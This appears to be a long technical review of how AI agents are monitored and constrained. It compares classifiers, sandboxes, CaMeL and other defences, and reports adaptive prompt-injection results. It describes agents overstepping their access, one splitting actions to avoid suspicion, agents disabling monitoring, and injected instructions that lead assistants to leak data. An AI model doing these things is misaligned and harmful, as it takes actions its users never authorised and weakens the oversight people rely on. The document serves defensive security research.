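The first version blocked actions under more than twenty default rules, which covered mass deletions, sending internal data to outside services, disabling logs and skipping code review, among other things. The list has since grown a lot and now includes, for example, removing a test that guards a security feature and merging a code change that no person has approved. A user can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce them. However, a limit can disappear when Claude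 Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold.

A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The first version ended the session if no user was available. The current one instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which suits overnight jobs but gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

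Agents can delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent, so a task the user never wanted could look fully authorised from inside the subagent's session. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts. It also reviews each action the subagent takes and the whole history at the end, in case an injection took over the subagent partway through.

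### Why the second stage lets more through

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that the filter clears go ahead. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and decides whether to uphold the block.

Anthropic published these results for the filter alone and for the two stages together in March 2026:

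| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful review reads only actions that the filter has flagged. It can withdraw an alarm but can't raise a new one, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Judging by the figures, it does distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones, since it withdrew about 95% of the false alarms but only 11% of the correct alarms about overeager actions and 4% of those about data leaving the company.

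Anthropic accepts these extra misses to make the agent usable. The filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, or about one in twelve, compared with about 40 for both stages. Few people would tolerate wrongful blocks that often. They would probably turn the monitor off, as many did with the approval requests. How many alarms are real also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. The filter also keeps costs down, because most actions never need the slower reasoning.

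In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. A step-by-step review leaves more room for wrongly justifying an action than a filter instructed to block when in doubt. This may be why misses rose so sharply on overeager actions, where the agent is usually doing something close to what the user wanted.

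The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. The true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the sample leaves out any harm that went unnoticed.

Anthropic says auto mode is clearly better for people who would otherwise disable all checks, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for routine work but checks each tool call by hand when the agent touches production systems.

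Developers can improve a monitor without retraining the agent it watches. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks and found that it missed 12% of them. That rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting.

### The classifier against 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of auto mode and people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

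The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length. Keeping the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. People might pay more attention if they saw only the occasional doubtful request, but probably not enough to change the result.

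The experiment is good evidence that people click through approval requests, and it supports the claim that the monitor does better than a typical user. It is weaker evidence about careful developers working on their own code, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak at judging whether a user consented to something. Because the experiment measured only dangerous commands, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore has to be read alongside a false alarm rate, and the 0.4% rate from March is for an earlier version.

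Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

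This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for production systems, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions will include more serious accidents even if manual approval is just as safe. Anthropic also counted harm only among flagged sessions, which may not resemble the others.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only about 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with their permission checks off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The test shows more about a monitor's value for GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer. The attacks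 had been optimised against an older Claude model, so none were adapted to the systems tested.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex's reviewer, a second Codex agent called Auto-review, checks fewer actions than auto mode does. Codex runs most of its actions in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the main agent can reach. Auto-review checks an action only when the main agent requests access outside the sandbox.

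Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run untrusted code, steal secrets or upload data. The second rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included injections that aimed to delete or tamper with data, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed with Auto-review's assessment that the missed cases were not serious.

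Trajectory Labs' result looks worse than that. The attack success rate fell from 19.03% to 5.83%, so nearly a third of the attacks that would have succeeded still did. The two tests used different scenarios, tools and models, so the discrepancy could have several causes. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review soon after the outside test. Anthropic, which paid for that test, sells a competing product.

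Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review is not built to catch an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could phrase a harmful request so that it looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. They recommend adding a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

### Reading the whole session afterwards

In March, OpenAI already had an AI monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model, and read each session after it ended. It had access to the entire conversation, including the tool outputs and written reasoning that auto mode's classifier never receives.

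The monitor covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, the monitor reviewed it, assigned a category and severity if it was suspicious, and sent the more severe cases to human reviewers.

Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately pursues a hidden goal. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert. Many of these came from OpenAI staff testing the system, so the number of genuine cases could be well below 1,000, but OpenAI gave no exact share.

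The monitor mostly found agents trying too hard to finish a task. In one case, an agent was denied access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on an approach that complied. The review came too late to stop these attempts, but OpenAI discovered that its own standing instructions to the agent had encouraged them. It rewrote the instructions, which made similar incidents less frequent across all sessions but did not eliminate them. Blocking the agent's action would have protected only that one session.

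OpenAI's main evidence for the monitor's accuracy was that it flagged every incident employees had reported independently, as well as some they had not. Critics pointed out that this is a weak test, because employees report only what they happen to notice, and an agent trying to avoid detection would presumably hide from them too. They wanted to know how the monitor performs against attacks designed to evade it.

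One of the monitor's developers replied that the agent would first have to think of such an attack. Current models reason in writing before they act and seem unable to control what that reasoning reveals, so the monitor should catch an agent while it is still considering the attack. The developer added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

This reply is reasonable for current models but doesn't address the criticism about measurement. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real work in several ways. The low alert counts could therefore mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses misbehavior.

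*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found new weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported that agents had switched monitoring off.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the system in layers, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes. Activation probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal computations. A model then reviews the session, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI now evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and audits current traffic, which is a much stronger test than checking whether it agrees with employees' reports.

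### Before the action or after it

The three monitors differ in when they act and how much they read:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitor, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it reviews | Before an action runs | Before an action leaves the sandbox | Within 30 minutes of a session's end |
| What it reviews | Actions outside the exempt tiers | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Whole sessions, including reasoning |
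| What follows an alarm | The action does not run | The action does not run | People investigate |
| Cost of a false alarm | The agent retries or asks the user | The agent retries or asks the user | A reviewer's time |

Only a review before the action can prevent irreversible harm, such as a leaked password. That review has to be quick, and it has to happen before anyone knows how the session will turn out. A review afterwards can use the strongest available model and take the whole session into account. IT Brief UK notes that faster reviews could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen.

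Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also argues for live checking because, once an injection has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request and an investigator has nothing to find. This is a good argument where the agent's operator keeps only a list of requests. It is weaker for OpenAI's internal monitor, which also reads tool outputs and could find the injected text there.

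### Monitoring written reasoning

OpenAI's monitors read an agent's reasoning and Anthropic's do not, and there are good reasons for both choices. Reasoning can reveal a harmful plan while every action still looks innocent. Anthropic withholds it because it can also contain persuasive excuses, which could easily mislead a classifier that has to decide within moments whether to approve an action.

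Anthropic describes classifiers that block actions and monitors that read a model's reasoning as complementary. A classifier can block an action even if the model's reasoning conceals the harmful aim behind it. When actions look harmless but the reasoning reveals their purpose, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it.

A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only while it reflects what the model is doing. Developers could accidentally undermine this if they reward reasoning that looks good during training, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade models' reasoning during training, but it has disclosed that it mistakenly graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, though it could not rule out subtler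 effects.

Another concern is that a model monitoring agents built on the same model might not report them if it started to scheme. OpenAI's developers take this seriously and have several monitors, including older models, read each session. They still rely mainly on the newest model because it is the most capable, and because the misbehaviour they see comes from an excessive focus on finishing the task. A reviewer with the same fault can still notice it in another agent's work, but it would be much less dependable at detecting agents that were working together.

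### Overreach, gradual harm and actions nobody checks

Monitors work best on harmful actions that have no attacker behind them. Auto mode stopped three such actions. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent, which needed only read access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the whole cloud account. A third tried to shut down processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of GPUs.

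The classifier could apply its general rules to situations no tester had imagined. For example, its rule against sending internal data outside the company also covered a failed upload. This is the strongest argument for monitoring agents as well as testing them.

Gradual harm is harder to detect. In the access-denied case at OpenAI, the agent divided part of its work into smaller steps so that no single step looked suspicious. The monitor caught this because it read the whole session. Auto mode's classifier also receives the earlier tool calls in a session, which gives it some protection. But neither design helps much if the steps are spread over separate sessions, or over several agents with separate records. Developers who sell access to a model may not be able to tell which requests belong together. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic could not reliably group its outside customers'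 requests into sessions, so it judged each tool call alone.

Missing context causes a similar problem with a single action. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it doesn't know enough about the user's systems. For example, deleting a test copy of a database is fine, but the command to delete the real one may look the same.

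A monitor also can't flag an action it never reviews. Auto mode exempts some actions from review to stay fast, and these exemptions can be large. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something fell outside the classifier's scope. OpenAI's figure for its internal monitor is far smaller, at less than 0.1%, but the uncovered sessions came mostly from unusual setups, where unusual behaviour may be more likely. Coverage also depends on settings. Anthropic has now made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions, but users can turn it off.

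Finally, a monitor that compares actions with the user's wishes has little basis for flagging a harmful action when the instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send out stored login details. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction was in the employee's own prompt, a classifier would have treated it as the user's request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as keeping the login details out of its reach and blocking the connection it used to send them.

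## The case for limiting what an agent can do

Some security researchers would apply the lesson of Anthropic's exercise with the stolen login details to every agent. They doubt both kinds of detection, because a red-teamer can miss an attack and a monitor can misjudge one. They would rather assume that an attacker will sometimes take control of an agent, and make sure it can't do much harm when that happens.

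### Why prompt injection may never go away

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a version of this argument, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Developers learned to send their own commands and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

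A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what comes next in a single stream of text. Developers can train it to prioritize the user's instructions, or mark which text is only data, but neither creates that separation. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting for them. On this view, developers can make attacks rarer and less damaging but may never stop them completely. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

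In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the problem to the feature that makes these models useful: "LLMs follow instructions in content." Vendors advertise detectors that catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that rate a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points to the dangerous commands it still missed in Anthropic's August experiment and wants more independent tests.

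Damianakis and Psounis describe a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but probably never eliminate it. They cite OpenAI's article on its Atlas browser as well as Willison, so the view extends beyond critics of AI defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes treating the model as an unreliable component and securing the system around it, as engineers already do with other software.

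This argument is based on how current models work, so it may not apply to a later design that keeps instructions and data apart. Training has also made successful attacks much rarer, as GPT-5.6's results show. But the case for limits requires only that some attacks keep getting through, and the published success rates support that. Limits also help when there is no attacker, because a blocked command does no damage even if the agent was merely overeager.

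### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

The oldest of these designs is least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. A sandbox like the one around Codex enforces part of it. The operating system or a network gateway, not the model, controls what the agent can reach. If a web address is not on the approved list, the connection fails, no matter how persuasive the text that led the agent to try it. Willison trusts such fixed rules more than auto mode's classifier because an AI system may not give the same answer every time.

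OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains how a company can narrow an agent's permissions to one task. Starting the task creates a token that records who asked for the work and for what purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers a particular resource and action. The resource checks the credential's authority when the agent acts, and a more sensitive action needs a new grant. An attacker who steals the credential gets little access for only a short time.

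In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The project contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The project's rules block both changes, and the agent's permissions let it propose a fix but not merge one. The agent may still waste time or suggest bad code, but the harm does not reach the live product.

David C recommends setting an agent's permissions by a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't use its payment system, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

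OpenAI also offers ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. An injection can still reach the model and distort its answer. According to OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, the mode removes some functionality and suits people at elevated risk rather than everyone. Willison welcomed it but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

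### The Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and extends it beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

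- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives three examples of agents that follow the rule:

| Agent | What it can do freely | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use private data | A person confirms bookings, and the agent can't open web addresses it made up |
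| Web research assistant | Read the web and send requests to any site | The browser holds no saved logins, and the agent gets little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Access and change company systems | The agent reads only material from trusted authors |

An agent may also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

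Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The coding agent in the table follows the rule but could still delete the wrong branches. Human approval, the fallback, is also weak, as Anthropic's experiment with testers showed.

### One hostile email under two sets of permissions

In Meta's main example, a user asks an assistant that manages their inbox to summarise new mail and answer anything urgent. One message is spam containing injected instructions to collect private information from the inbox and email it to the attacker, and the assistant follows them.

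| Step | Assistant can email anyone | Assistant can email only approved contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the spam | Follows the injection | Follows the injection |
| Searches the inbox | Finds the private information | Finds the private information |
| Tries to email the attacker | The email goes out | The mail tool refuses, or asks the user |
| Outcome | The attacker has the information | The information stays in the account, and the log shows a refused email |

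Limiting what an agent can do doesn't make its model any harder to fool. If an email assistant receives enough emails designed to trick it, one will probably succeed whether or not the assistant is restricted, but only an unrestricted assistant will then send the attacker anything.

The second assistant could still give the user a misleading summary or send phishing messages to the user's friends, who are on the approved list. If the list automatically includes everyone who has ever written to the user, the attacker joins it by sending the spam. Even sending email to the user's own address can be unsafe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user without approval, and Willison describes how images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them.

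The restriction also has a daily cost, because the assistant can't reply to a new customer without asking.

### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A fixed list of contacts allows or blocks an address regardless of why the agent is writing to it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also tracks where the address came from. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, a privileged one that plans and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text.

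Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and keeps a record of its source.
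3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the recipient is a known, trusted address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

An injection in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. But the injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original proposal had no defence against this, so CaMeL adds the tracking and the policies.

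### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

In CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo, two injections succeeded, and neither was a clear failure of the design. One counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. In the other, the user had told the agent to follow a document's payment instructions.

Several 2026 papers, including *SecureClaw*, *Kairos* and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands), reran CaMeL to compare it with their own systems.

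| Rerun | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | All of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| *Kairos* | All of AgentDojo, policies on | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking tasks, policies on | 0 of 588 completed runs | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking tasks, policies off | 5 of 622 completed runs | 67% to 71% |

With no defence, the agent in *Kairos* completed 87.0% of harmless tasks, and 28.3% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent then completed less than half as many harmless tasks.

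These groups had little reason to tune a competitor's system. CaMeL also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit, so a rerun that didn't add this information would understate CaMeL's performance. But the banking results suggest that much of the loss is real, since turning on the policies roughly halved the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues found that the policies made many tasks impossible.

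CaMeL stays fairly secure with its policies off because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never include. Separating the plan from the data is enough to stop those attacks. In the other 47, the plan already contains a step the attacker can use, such as a payment. Stopping those attacks requires policies, which cause most of CaMeL's drawbacks.

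### Extending and repairing CaMeL

Newer designs recover much of the lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can decide, before it reads any outside data, which untrusted values a task may use. With its checks always on, the agent completed 75% of harmless banking tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could leak private data, and proved that their own interpreter doesn't have this kind of flaw. *Kairos* reports that its own system completed 84.6% of harmless tasks and that 1.3% of attacks succeeded.

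*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together. In the paper's example, three agents all run CaMeL. The first retrieves job applicants' details from a database that contains an injection. The second pastes a summary into its instructions to the third, which sends messages. The third treats those instructions as coming from its user, so it follows the injection and emails the details to an outsider. The attack works because the untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

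The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. The policies were off throughout, and task completion would probably fall further with them on.

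Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations it might encounter. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker still couldn't add steps, but could use a deceptive web page to steer the agent into the wrong branch.

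### The price of limits and the harm they allow

The most common objection is that limits make agents less useful, as CaMeL does. Damianakis and Psounis tested three other defences that restrict the system around the model and found that they reduced success on harmless tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The loss varies a lot with the model and the setup. Agents using Progent, one of the three defences, completed 60.8% of harmless tasks in *SecureClaw*'s tests and 82.1% in *Kairos*'s.

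Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, along with the risk that users who get too many requests will approve them all. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to get right. CaMeL's rules also apply to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they can't naturally express requirements about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually finish something it started.

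In practice, permissions are often too wide. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only the web domains on an approved list, but the list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker with an account could receive stolen files. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar list, which included a public site that lets anyone record incoming data. Restricting domains was the right kind of limit, but in each product one bad entry was enough to defeat it.

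A permitted action can also be the wrong one. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. If the supplier and amount are within its limits, the agent could renew the subscription even though nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. The payment document in CaMeL's evaluation is a harder case. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever a file specifies and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent does exactly what the user asked. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of what tracking the flow of data can achieve, because stopping the payment requires someone to judge that the file's contents look suspicious.

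### The work left for testing and monitoring

Testers can check whether the limits hold without first fooling the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the hijacking had already succeeded, and checks whether the surrounding system blocks it. This test can find an overly broad permission even when the model resists every known injection. Ordinary red-teaming is still necessary for harm that limiting permissions can't prevent, such as a misleading summary.

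Monitors are most useful for actions that the limits allow, like the subscription renewal, where someone has to compare the action with what the user wanted. Limits also give monitors better evidence. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may expose an attack early. In the inbox example, the refused email is a much clearer warning than another sent message. Meta hopes that AI monitors will eventually supervise agents that need all three properties but run in the background, where stopping to ask a person is impractical.

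## Do the reported gains survive an attacker who adapts?

Most published defences achieved their low attack success rates on fixed test sets, as CaMeL did on AgentDojo. When researchers have tested published defences with adaptive attacks, most of the reported gains have disappeared. The newest models from the leading developers resist these attacks much better, though not perfectly, and the attack success rate for the same model can be 0% on one test and above 50% on another.

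### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using methods chosen for each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

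| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How often the adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
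| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% to 95% for MELON |

Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. AgentDojo's stock injections succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, 2% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues used trained attackers, search-based attackers and more than 500 people in an online contest. They also ran gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find text that makes a bad answer more likely. None of these methods was new. Earlier evaluations had mostly replayed old attacks, or run a generic method with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

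An attacker who knows the defence does even better. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human contestants succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search attack 69%. But the human figure pools hundreds of people's attempts, so it doesn't mean that a typical person beats an automated attack.

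One objection is that these tests were too generous to the attacker. The search attack could see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They defend these choices by assuming, as is standard in computer security, that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. That is reasonable for an agent on general sale, because an attacker can subscribe to it and practise on their own account, but less so for an agent that runs only inside one company. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be most attackers.

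### What has changed since October 2025

Stock attacks no longer reveal differences between good models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) dates this to the autumn of 2025, when frontier models came to resist nearly every attack in the fixed benchmarks. Consistent with this, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran three coding agents on 244 combinations of an AgentDojo task and a stock injection in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In those 732 runs, no agent sent its monitor an action outside what the user had authorised. A new defence tested on these attacks with a current model would therefore appear to stop all of them even if it had no effect.

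Adaptive tests have also become cheap enough for small research groups to run. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to test ten defences, with five different models as the agent. The detector PIGuard blocked every stock injection aimed at GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's rewritten attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues had earlier reached a 71% success rate against the same detector. The two studies used different models and budgets, but 0%, 28% and 71% are all valid measurements of attack success against PIGuard, and a buyer who saw only the first would greatly overestimate its protection.

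*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Many defences check whether text looks like an injection, when it would be more useful to check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker can reword the text indefinitely, but has less freedom to disguise the action they want. Defences that rely on training have a different weakness, which is that their training examples cover too few attack strategies. In the paper's tests on a small open model, fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0% against this group.

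Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition researchers had already learned that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails quickly. Generating new attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used. GPT-Red's self-play uses this method. GPT-5.6's low failure rate against an adapting GPT-Red is the best sign so far that a gain can survive, although GPT-Red had also helped to train GPT-5.6.

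Some researchers now claim less for their defences. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, tested its defended model against PISmith, an attacker that learns from rewards. PISmith never got a signal it could use to improve, and the paper reports no adaptive result because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Such an attacker needs an occasional success to learn from. Without one, its failure doesn't show whether the defence is excellent or just strong enough to keep that attacker from starting to learn.

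Defences that limit the agent have had less adaptive testing than those inside the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), most of their headline figures still come from fixed test sets, and the field has no standard, independent adaptive test for systems such as CaMeL and Progent. There is more reason to expect these defences to hold up than a detector, because rewording an injection doesn't change a fixed rule. Ma and colleagues found that some of them still protected agents against AutoDojo. But an adaptive attacker would target the policies and the surrounding software, and CaMeL's designers have demonstrated that information can leak indirectly through side channels.

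### 464 people against 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues describe the largest test of indirect injection in which people could adapt to each model, a public contest that ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with specialised tools, 15 coding agents and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers controlled one passage in each scenario, such as a product review or a code comment. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

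Participants could see an agent's response, revise the attack and try again as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The organisers hid the models' names, so nobody could choose a target by reputation.

The reported success rates count all of these tries. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The first rate is closer to what a defender sees in the logs, and the second is closer to how often attackers are right when they think they have succeeded.

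Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, but participants still attacked it successfully in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and attacks on it succeeded in all 37. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, even after thousands of attempts. If the models had only a few weaknesses, the pace should have slowed as participants exhausted them.

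More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. The developer seemed to matter more, with the Claude and GPT models much safer than most others.

### Why replayed attacks flatter strong models

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, against all 13 models and two more. This measures how often an attack written for one model also works on another.

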